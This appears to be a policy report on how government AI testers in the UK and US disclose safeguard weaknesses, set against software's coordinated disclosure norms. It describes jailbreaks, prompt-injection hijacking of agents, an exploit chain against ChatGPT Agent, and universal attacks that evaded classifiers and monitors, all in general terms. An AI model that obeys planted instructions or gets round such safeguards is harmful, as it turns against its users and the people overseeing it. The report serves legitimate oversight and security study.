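# How government AI testers disclose the safeguard weaknesses they find

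## Who the government testers are and how software flaws are normally disclosed

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test commercial AI systems, often before public release. As part of this work, their staff try to make a system give help that its developer has set it up to refuse, such as help with a biological weapon. When they succeed, the developer needs the details to fix the system, but a malicious user could use the same details immediately. The testers must then decide whom to tell, how soon, and in how much detail.

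Software security has dealt with the problem of disclosing flaws for decades. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw (the finder) tells the company that can fix it, allows time for the fix, and then publishes. Governments began testing AI safeguards only in 2023 and have no routine as settled.

### Safeguards in layers

A chatbot sold to the public usually has more than one layer of protection, and these protections are called safeguards. The innermost layer is the model itself, which developers train to refuse certain requests. Many developers also run classifiers, which are separate, smaller models that check what the user sends or what the main model writes and block whatever they classify as harmful. The next layer is monitoring, in which automated tools and staff look for suspicious patterns in how people use the service, sometimes across many conversations,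 and which can lead to account bans. A safeguard weakness is a flaw that lets someone get past any of these protections.

If a user finds a wording that the model does not refuse, a classifier can still check the first lines of the answer and stop the rest. The user has then got past one layer but has nothing useful. If the wording also gets past the classifier, the user gets the answer, and monitoring can only detect the account and close it before more answers follow. A user who gets past every layer can get harmful help repeatedly because the account stays open.

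Saying that testers "broke" a model therefore means little unless the reader knows which safeguard layers were running. Developers sometimes give trusted testers a helpful-only model, which is a version without the refusals, or switch off one layer to let them measure another. Breaking the model under those conditions does not show that a paying customer could do the same.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. The downloaded copy keeps its trained refusals but lacks the classifiers, monitoring and bans that the developer applies on its own servers. A user with modest skill can train the refusals away, and nobody can recall the file. CAISI also tests open-weight models and has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

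A jailbreak, which developers also call a "bypass", is an input or method that makes a model answer requests its safeguards should block. For example, an online bookshop might have an assistant that must never give away the ending of a novel. If a customer finds a phrasing that gets it to reveal the ending of one detective story but works for nothing else, that is a narrow jailbreak. A universal jailbreak would be something like a fixed passage that the customer can put in front of any question to make the assistant reveal every ending, hand out staff discount codes and ignore the shop's other rules. Universality is a matter of degree, since testers can only try a method on a sample of blocked requests and count how many get through.

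In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads on someone else's behalf. The bookshop's assistant reads customer reviews to summarise them. An author can post a review containing an instruction to recommend his own book, without ever talking to the assistant. The assistant obeys, and a customer who asked for advice gets an advertisement. Security researchers call the planted instruction a prompt injection.

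### The British institute

The UK body grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team the government had built over four months in 2023 to evaluate the most advanced models. On 2 November 2023, as the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park closed, the government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, announcing the change in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security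 from the start. The new partnerships were probably the larger change. The institute set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, agreed to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and was to build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre.

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it does not have a regulator's independence. The Institute says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, with senior people who came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In October 2026 ministers promised a further £120 million, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

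The most relevant staff here are specialists in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to make learning systems fail. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times profile reprinted in The Star, describes four of them in an office on Parliament Square trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it declined, they used their own algorithm. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites the parent department's annual report as saying that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities across all its pre-release testing.

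### The American centre

The US AI Safety Institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. On 29 August 2024 it signed separate memoranda of understanding with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements would give the institute access to major new models before and after their release, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the developers.

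Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security. He made the centre industry's main point of contact in the government and told it to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of demonstrable risks such as cyber-attacks and biological or chemical weapons, and look for backdoors in the systems of foreign adversaries.

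The centre stayed within NIST. By December 2025, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, its work included measuring how vulnerable AI systems are to jailbreaks and prompt injections, and attacking AI agents to find their faults (red-teaming). It was recruiting software engineers, machine-learning researchers, cyber specialists and biologists for offices in San Francisco and Washington. It also worked closely with the intelligence agencies.

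By October 2026 the centre had a third name, CAISSI, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It was called CAISI until that autumn. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with the new term put in.

The US centre's position has meanwhile weakened. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre no longer published its reports on how safely particular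 systems performed. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff now report informally to a White House office. The centre still issues general guidance. On 16 October, it joined the National Security Agency and the cyber-defence agency CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that break their operators' controls during training or testing.

### Testing by consent

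Neither body can make a company hand over a model. The British institute has no legal power to do so, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that giving it one would take legislation. Companies work with the American centre "on a voluntary basis", according to NIST. Serious safeguard testing also requires more access than a customer has. For the collaborations that Anthropic and OpenAI described in 2025, the companies gave British testers non-public tools and details of how their safeguards worked, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. A tester that published a finding over a company's objection would risk losing access to that company's next model.

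Testers can also lose access for political reasons. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until US agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic then stopped UK officials from reviewing its new Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The White House gave way after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, ending an interruption of 17 days.

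### How a software flaw reaches the public

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) say the norms for disclosing software flaws go back some 40 years and have, in many cases, shortened the time between finding a flaw and fixing it. They doubt that the same norms fit machine learning unchanged. No law sets the sequence for most software, but finders and vendors (the companies that make the product) broadly follow these steps.

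1. Report. The finder writes privately to the vendor's security team, naming the affected versions and explaining how to reproduce the flaw, often with a small demonstration program. Many finders state in this first message when they intend to publish. A finder who gets no reply, or whose flaw affects many vendors at once, can go to a coordinator, a third party that passes reports to everyone concerned. The best-known in the United States is CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.
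2. Confirmation. The vendor's engineers reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is, commonly on a public scale from 0 to 10. Someone reserves a CVE number, an entry in the shared catalogue of known flaws, so that everybody can later refer to the same thing. Vendors sometimes dispute a report at this stage.
3. Fix. The vendor writes a patch, checks that it breaks nothing else, and looks for similar mistakes nearby. Good vendors let the finder try the patch.
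4. Embargo. From the report until the agreed date, everyone who knows keeps quiet. The circle often has to widen, because other companies build the flawed code into their own products and need time as well. An embargo can end early if the news leaks or attackers start to use the flaw.
5. Joint advisory. On the agreed day the vendor releases the patch, if it has not done so already, and vendor and finder publish together. The advisory names the affected versions, the severity and the version that cures the problem, and it credits the finder. Full technical details may follow later.

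### Why finders set deadlines

An embargo without an end date gives a vendor little reason to hurry, because the flaw causes no embarrassment while it stays secret and the engineers who could fix it have other work. Meanwhile, users are running a product that an attacker may already know how to break into, since researchers quite often find the same flaw independently. A deadline puts pressure on the vendor to act and spares the finder from arguing about each extension.

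Under a policy adopted in 2000, CERT/CC publishes software flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish earlier or later in unusual circumstances, such as active attacks, an especially serious threat, or a fix that requires changing an established standard.

Project Zero, a Google team that has looked for flaws in Google's and other companies' products since 2014, gives vendors 90 days to release a patch. If a vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes the technical details immediately. Since 2021, if the vendor patches in time, the team has waited another 30 days after the patch to publish them, so that users can install it. A vendor that needs slightly longer can ask for a 14-day grace period. For flaws that attackers are already using, the limit is seven days. The July 2025 version of the policy kept these rules and added an experiment in which,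 about a week after reporting a flaw, the team publicly names the vendor and product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline, but no technical details.

Google added the 14-day grace period in February 2015, after a dispute with Microsoft. The month before, Project Zero had published a Windows flaw on day 90, two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch. Microsoft complained that the decision seemed less like principle than an attempt to catch it out, and that customers might suffer for it. The complaint had merit, because publishing before the patch gives attackers a description of a flaw that users cannot yet fix. Project Zero argues that such cases are rare and that the pressure makes other vendors fix flaws faster. By its own figures, vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Deadlines probably helped,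 but vendors were also improving their update systems over those years, and the averages don't show how much each contributed.

Even Project Zero makes exceptions to its 90-day deadline. On 1 June 2017 it told Intel, AMD and ARM about the processor flaws later named Meltdown and Spectre, and it agreed to wait until 9 January 2018 to publish because the repairs involved chips, operating systems and cloud providers. Outsiders noticed the unusual patches and speculation spread, so the parties published on 3 January instead.

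### One case with dates

In February 2022, the programmer Max Kellermann traced corrupted log files to a flaw in Linux, the operating system used on most servers and in Android phones. The flaw, which became known as Dirty Pipe, let any user of a machine overwrite files they only had permission to read.

| Date (2022) | Day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | 0 | Kellermann reports the flaw to the Linux security team, with a demonstration and a proposed patch |
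| 21 February | 1 | He confirms it on a phone and tells Android's security team; on the Linux developers' advice he posts the patch publicly without mentioning security |
| 23 February | 3 | Linux releases corrected versions |
| 24 February | 4 | Google adds the patch to Android's code |
| 28 February | 8 | Kellermann alerts the companies and volunteers who package Linux for users |
| 7 March | 15 | He publishes the full account |

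The corrected code was public from day 1, but the reason for the change stayed secret until day 15. CERT/CC's limit would have run out on 6 April and Project Zero's on 21 May, so neither would have taken effect. Project Zero's extra 30 days, counted from the release on 23 February, would have withheld the technical details until 25 March, 18 days after Kellermann published them. He could move quickly because he sent a working fix with his report.

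## Agreeing access, confidentiality and publication before testing starts

Max Kellermann could decide when to disclose Dirty Pipe, a Linux vulnerability, because anyone can download Linux and test it. A government team that wants to test a chatbot's safeguards before release has to get the system from the developer, who can attach conditions. Those conditions, few of which are public, largely determine what happens to any weakness the team finds, including whether anyone outside the company hears about it.

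### What the agreements contain

NIST announced the August 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic in a press release and does not appear to have published the text of either. The release covers access, joint research and feedback to the companies, but not who may publish a finding or when.

In May 2026 the American centre announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which does not describe the changes. According to the announcement, developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. By then the centre had completed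 more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. The same month, the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website on the three new agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Microsoft gave its own account in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which also covers a new agreement with the British institute. Microsoft and the American center will develop shared datasets and procedures for attacking AI systems to find their faults. Microsoft will also work with the British institute to study how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and how well safeguards contain them. The company promises to share what it learns but does not say who decides what to share.

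The UK has published more, including the full texts of the memoranda its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed with three developers in 2025. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the AI Security Institute and Anthropic continue their joint research on capabilities and security risks. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) adds a possible programme for sharing technical information. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) has the firmest wording. It runs for 36 months and gives the institute priority technical access to Google DeepMind's frontier models.

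All three memoranda are voluntary and have no legal force. None has terms on confidentiality or on reporting or publishing weaknesses. Each has a clause preserving any binding agreements between the parties, so the working terms for testing are probably in separate documents. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also suggests this, as it mentions the company's "respective agreements" with the two bodies.

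Members of Parliament have learned little more. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told an MP that the full details of the memoranda were on the government's website, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That was correct, but the published details do not explain what the institute may say after it breaks a safeguard. Parallel Parliament also records that two months earlier Narayan declined to list the models the institute had received, citing commercial and security sensitivities, but said the institute aims to publish results where it can.

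Freedom-of-information requests do not appear to have produced a testing agreement from either country so far. In September 2025 somebody asked the culture department for its access agreements, memoranda and contracts with a list of companies that included Anthropic. DCMS (2025) withheld everything on grounds of cost. That department does not run the AI Security Institute, so its refusal does not show how DSIT would respond. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) describes another request, which drew an admission that DSIT had run no trials under the OpenAI memorandum in seven months. That reply concerned the use of AI in government, not safety tests.

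### What the testers received in 2025

Much more is public about access. On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described the access they had given the government testers. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the British institute had worked on the company's safeguards against biological misuse since May, through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Both institutes had tested successive versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company trains on artificial examples generated from a written list of rules.

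| Access | What it speeds up | What it means for a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard prototypes (both companies) | Testers find a weakness before launch, while the developer can still redesign the safeguard | The weakness may never have existed in a product on sale |
| Helpful-only and partly protected models (both companies) | Testers build an attack against a bare model and refine it as the layers return. They also know what a complete harmful answer looks like and can score a partial one against it | An ordinary attacker meets all the layers at once and may not know whether an answer is any good |
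| Classifier scores (Anthropic) | Testers see whether a change brings an input closer to passing | The attack works for a customer too, but a customer sees only that the system blocked a request and would need more attempts to find it |
| Reasoning of monitoring models (OpenAI) | Testers read the text a monitoring model writes on the way to its verdict, and so learn why it missed something | An outsider has to guess at the reason |
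| Internal policy and design documents (both companies) | Testers go straight to the likely gaps | An outsider does not know exactly which requests the company prohibits or how the layers fit together |
| Accounts exempt from bans (OpenAI) | Testers can fail repeatedly and carry on | Failed attempts could cost an ordinary attacker the account before any attempt succeeds |

Access to classifier scores, monitor reasoning and policy documents helps testers find attacks faster without changing the system being tested. An attack found this way works just as well for an ordinary customer, so if it leaks, anyone who obtains it can use it without privileged access. Switching off a safeguard layer changes the system, so findings made that way may not apply to the product.

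Exemption from bans falls somewhere between these. Bans come after detection, so a finished attack may well work once from an ordinary account. The exemption mostly affects how hard the attack was to develop and how long anyone could keep using it.

OpenAI stressed in its post that real attackers would lack these resources and conditions, and that some of the failures would be much harder for them to reach. This is fair, although the company had an obvious interest in saying it. But attackers also outnumber a government team, have no launch date to meet, and need only one success if they share it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models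 for many developers, and Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager who has reported jailbreaks as an outsider. Their result suggests that special access often makes weaknesses easier for testers to find, but isn't what makes them possible.

Testers would therefore help the public most by naming the safeguard layers that were running and reporting whether the finished attack also worked from an ordinary account. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent came close. The team used early access to learn how the system fitted together, then attacked the version OpenAI had released.

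Deep access also gives developers a legitimate reason for secrecy. Anthropic gave the testers a record of known weaknesses, specific prohibited requests, and the criteria for judging answers. A leak of that material would help an attacker more than most single jailbreaks would.

Confidentiality can also protect the tester. Anthropic says on its transparency pages, updated in July 2026, that outside evaluators reach its models over an online connection, with settings that prevent content from being stored where eligible. Where those settings apply, the company would presumably depend on the tester's report to learn how an attack worked.

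### The terms a tester has to settle

No contract has been published, so the best guide to the terms is the practice of the past two years. In 2025 the main accounts came from the companies. The AI Security Institute's post on the collaborations ran to a few paragraphs and referred readers to the developers' accounts, and NIST did the same. Letting the developer publish has advantages, because it knows which fixes are live and which details would still help an attacker, and it is more likely to hand over its next model if it controls the announcement. But it also chooses what to leave out, and readers have no second account to compare unless the tester publishes too, even briefly.

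A tester's right to publish is of little use if its own government can withdraw it. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let publication resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Those assessments were general evaluations, so with even these banned, CAISI seems unlikely to publish a safeguard weakness on its own initiative.

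Most testers would want the developer to read a draft, so that it can correct mistakes about its own system, ask for the removal of dangerous detail and confirm that the fix has reached users. But if the company can also veto publication, outsiders cannot tell whether a silent tester found nothing or found serious weaknesses. Companies have legal as well as commercial reasons to want a veto. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer may avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help plaintiffs prove negligence, and a government report would be such a record. A review period with a fixed end would keep most of the benefit of the company's checks without giving it a formal veto. Even then, the company could deter a tester from publishing because it controls access to its next model.

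Whether the tester may warn other developers matters most for universal jailbreaks, some of which work on several companies' models. The institutes are unusually well placed to notice this. *Artificial Intelligence* (Parallel Parliament, 2025) reports that the British one alone had tested more than 30 models by October 2025. As in software, the reason to tell everyone affected is that competitors' customers are exposed too. But the attack may reveal how the first company built its safeguards, and every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. A sensible term would let the tester pass on the attack without the confidential design details, or try it on competitors' public products and report any success as a separate finding.

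Developers can also share information themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

US government testing is set up so that findings can reach other agencies. NIST says that experts from other agencies may join evaluations and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group the centre convenes on AI and national security. Agencies that defend against biological or cyber-attacks need to know when a widely sold model can help an attacker. But some of the same agencies might prefer to use the weakness, and a developer might hesitate to give deep access if it cannot find out who will read the results. If officials classify a finding, the tester may be unable to explain it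 fully to the engineers who have to fix it.

Government testers also share information with allied institutes. The American and British governments agreed in 2024 to share information and exchange staff, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, and NIST says CAISI completed its 2025 evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic with the British institute. The UK also signed a memorandum with Australia, which was still setting up its own institute. The two countries aim to share information on emerging capabilities, risks and testing practice, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). General knowledge like this is much easier to share than the details of one company's unfixed weakness.

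Sharing between institutes avoids duplicated work and lets one institute check another's result, but each new partner adds people and computers that the developer has to trust. Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* describes this as a trade-off between protecting companies' technology and encouraging them to open their models to a growing list of institutes. Technical methods might ease this trade-off. CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for secure computation between organisations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. If such methods mature, an institute could perhaps run a test without holding everything the test uses.

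Of the terms in a testing agreement, the length of secrecy is where software practice is clearest and AI practice most obscure. A fixed period, like CERT/CC's 45 days, keeps pressure on the developer. Secrecy until the fix is ready protects users better but lets the company control the timing. There is an argument for keeping some material secret indefinitely, because instructions for a weapon remain dangerous after the developer patches the model that wrote them. That argument applies to the harmful answers and perhaps the exact inputs, but not to the fact that testers got past a safeguard in a given month and the developer fixed it. An agreement could easily set a different period for each kind of information.

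### How bug bounties handle secrecy

Outsiders have seen secrecy terms that developers set in bug bounty programmes, which pay members of the public for reporting flaws. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute broadly welcomed such programmes for safeguard weaknesses in September 2025, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported.

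OpenAI and Anthropic both require participants in their bounty programmes on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's terms, which bar disclosure of "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent", and OpenAI's, which read "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Neither term has an end date, and it is legally unclear whether a participant may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA for the privilege of telling an organisation what is wrong with it.

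Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, has very different terms. Anyone can submit without signing an NDA. Finders may publish once they have coordinated the timing with the company, and they may tell other affected developers. The programme pays nothing. At least one major developer has therefore found terms close to ordinary coordinated disclosure workable for safeguard weaknesses.

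Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the cyber programme followed the US government's intervention over Fable 5. The subject matter probably explains some of it, because published weapons instructions stay dangerous in a way most cyber findings do not. That danger would justify withholding the outputs and prompts, but the weapons programmes also restrict disclosure of findings the company has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that NDAs protect harmful outputs and full prompts, let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and exempt reports to governments and other affected developers.

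Other developers often have no programme to join. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, exclude jailbreaks from their schemes for reporting flaws. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Government testers have far better contacts. They may also have better terms than the weapons bounties offer, but the public can check only the bounties' terms.

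### What developers promised in 2026

The suspension of Fable 5 that June led Anthropic to make its obligations to the US government more explicit in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, designated government partners will get expanded early access to the model and its safeguards and can test both before broad release. Anthropic will also assign technical staff to work with them and contribute computing capacity.

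It also committed to investigating significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notifying "appropriate government counterparts", and sharing the safeguards it builds in response so those counterparts can test them independently. It will show government partners its reports on malicious users before publishing them. The company will also join the cybersecurity vulnerability clearinghouse established by President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026.

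These promises reverse the usual direction of reporting, since the developer now tells the government about weaknesses that anyone has found. They are also loose, because "quickly" is not defined in days, Anthropic decides what is significant, and neither side has to tell the public or other developers. The British institute is not on the list.

Gizmodo reports that the June order also invites companies to give the federal government voluntary access up to 30 days before a wider release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The British work with OpenAI took more than two months to reach the first of its two launches, so a 30-day window would suit a single round of tests better than repeated rounds of attack and repair.

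According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in September 2026 to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Evaluators working inside a company could watch safeguards change from week to week without waiting for a test window before a launch, but they would also learn more of what the company wants to keep private. The contract they sign on arrival would determine whether they could disclose a serious weakness to a government or the public.

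## Reporting weaknesses and fixing them: the collaborations of 2025

The posts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025 also describe what happened after the testers found weaknesses. They cover three pieces of work: CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, the British institute's long test of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and both institutes' tests of Anthropic's classifiers.

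Almost all of the detail comes from the two companies. The AI Security Institute's notice described no findings, and CAISI (2025) only credited its research with "concrete security improvements" at both companies. OpenAI's system cards from that summer are a more useful check. The company wrote those too, but it did so while repairs were still under way, and they leave some issues unresolved.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

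ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025, carries out tasks for users. It can operate a web browser, run commands on a remote computer and read files from services such as Google Drive. It can also work on websites where the user has logged in, so anyone who took control of it could do far more than read a conversation.

CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the released version of ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI, a sophisticated attacker could under certain circumstances have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session, and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's team first concluded that the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it found that hijacking the agent bypassed those protections. The team combined the two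 flaws and a hijack into a single sequence, called an exploit chain, which worked about half the time. It also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

The speed makes sense for a software bug, and OpenAI itself calls the two flaws traditional cyber vulnerabilities. Such flaws usually sit in a particular piece of code or setting, so an engineer can reproduce the problem, fix it and check that the same steps no longer work. OpenAI also runs the product on its own servers, so it did not have to wait for users to install a patch, the delay that Project Zero's extra 30 days allow for. And an attacker needs every link in the chain to work, so repairing one can be enough to stop the attack.

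The hijack is a different kind of problem because there is no faulty line of code to correct. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that current agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions with untrusted outside material in a single input, and that attackers exploit this lack of separation. In a post about its Atlas browser, OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge and distinguishes it from ordinary software vulnerabilities.

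OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published at launch, reports that the model ignored planted instructions in 95% of one set of browser tests. When the instructions told the agent to fetch sensitive information, it resisted only 67% of the time, compared with 75% for an earlier OpenAI agent. Those tests covered the model alone, without the product's monitors, filters and user confirmations. The one-day fix probably closed the two software flaws and left hijacking about as feasible as before, although OpenAI does not say which part of the attack chain it changed.

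The 50% success rate and the one-day fix are OpenAI's own claims. The system card cannot confirm them, because OpenAI published it on launch day, before CAISI attacked the product. Press coverage adds little, since CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* relied on the companies' posts. It also reported that OpenAI's engineers had believed the flaws unexploitable, whereas OpenAI attributes that belief to CAISI. OpenAI's version is the original and probably correct. The difference matters because a vendor that wrongly dismisses a flaw at least has a report on file, while a tester who does so may never send one.

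A later case makes the repair time more believable. According to Townsend, a SecurityWeek contributor, the security company Zenity reported another flaw in ChatGPT's agents on Thursday, 4 June 2026. OpenAI accepted the finding within a day and fixed the flaw on Monday, 8 June. Zenity is a private company, so OpenAI's quick response to CAISI probably had more to do with the type of flaw than with CAISI's official status.

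### Four months on OpenAI's biological safeguards

Between May and August 2025, the British institute's testers looked for universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's biological safeguards. They had to get past the model's trained refusals and two stages of automated checks. A fast classifier picked out any conversation about biology and passed it to a slower monitoring model, which decided whether the user could safely see the reply.

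In each round, the institute attacked a prototype and OpenAI then strengthened it. The two sides met about once a week, as needed, and the testers worked directly with OpenAI's technical teams. OpenAI also built special test configurations in response to the institute's findings, so that the next attack could focus on a suspect part.

The OpenAI card for ChatGPT Agent describes the early rounds of testing, which began on o3, an earlier model with an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds of attack and repair, the testers found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI had patched all seven by the time it published the card but had not yet shared the updated system with the testers, so the product went on sale before they had checked the final repairs.

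By September, OpenAI had counted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. That is more than the seven universal attacks in July because reports continued into August and some concerned the product's settings rather than jailbreaks. OpenAI sorted the fixes into three kinds.

- Some reports led to engineering changes in the product. The institute had found settings that let malicious content enter or leave without triggering the moderation system at all. However accurate a classifier is, it cannot block text that never reaches it, so OpenAI had to change the configuration.
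- Others led to fixes in how OpenAI implemented its policy enforcement. The company gives no example. Presumably the written rule was sound and the systems that should have applied it did not do so properly.
- The rest led to more training for the classifiers. The institute had collected a set of universal jailbreaks against the monitoring system, some by hand and some with automated methods. OpenAI used the set both to improve its monitors and to measure the improvement.

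These remedies require different skills and amounts of time. Changing a setting can be quick once someone has found it. Retraining a classifier requires gathering examples and then checking that the new version doesn't block too many harmless questions.

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports that the institute found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals without making its answers any worse. OpenAI's monitor flagged the answers in most of these cases, but one jailbreak evaded every layer of safeguards, and the card says only that it "is being patched".

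Other testers did not get as far. OpenAI hired 19 people with biology PhDs, who produced 46 potential jailbreaks in about 380 hours. Only three contained information that OpenAI considered practically useful for a weapon, and OpenAI says the monitor would have blocked those. Participants on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan made more than 28,000 attempts. OpenAI reviewed 60 of the successful ones and concluded that the monitor would have stopped 58 and that the other two were grading errors. FAR.AI spent 80 hours and found one possible way past the monitoring system, but it made the answers much worse. The British institute, which had deeper access, was the only one of these outside testers to get good answers past all the safeguards. That is the best evidence in the cards that the government's involvement added something the company could not easily have bought.

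OpenAI defended the remaining gap by arguing that an ordinary user who tried to create this jailbreak would have set off many warnings and eventually lost the account. That argument does not apply to someone who receives the finished jailbreak. The risk was probably small while only the institute and OpenAI knew the method, but it would have grown if anyone else had found it before the patch was ready.

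OpenAI also reports the institute's final view that the safeguards of the full moderation system became substantially stronger over the collaboration. Towards the end, universal attacks required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags during development, so monitoring would probably have caught a malicious user who attempted one. The institute's own notice does not include this assessment, but it directs readers to OpenAI's post, which it would be unlikely to do if OpenAI had misrepresented its view. The assessment compares the safeguards at the end with those at the start, and does not estimate how long a well-resourced attacker with many accounts would need to get past them.

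### Anthropic's classifiers

The two institutes tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers before and after release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The institutes and Anthropic were in touch daily during critical phases. Anthropic gives five examples of what the testers found. The table orders them by how much Anthropic had to change, with the unfinished one last.

| What the testers found | What Anthropic did | Status in September 2025 |
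|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections that got past early classifiers | Patched the weaknesses | Fixed |
| Universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's own defences | Made targeted improvements to its filters | Improved |
| Harmful requests in disguised form | Improved detection so that it would recognise such content whatever the disguise | Improved |
| A sophisticated universal jailbreak that evaded the standard detection methods | Restructured the safeguard architecture instead of patching the single attack | Described as done |
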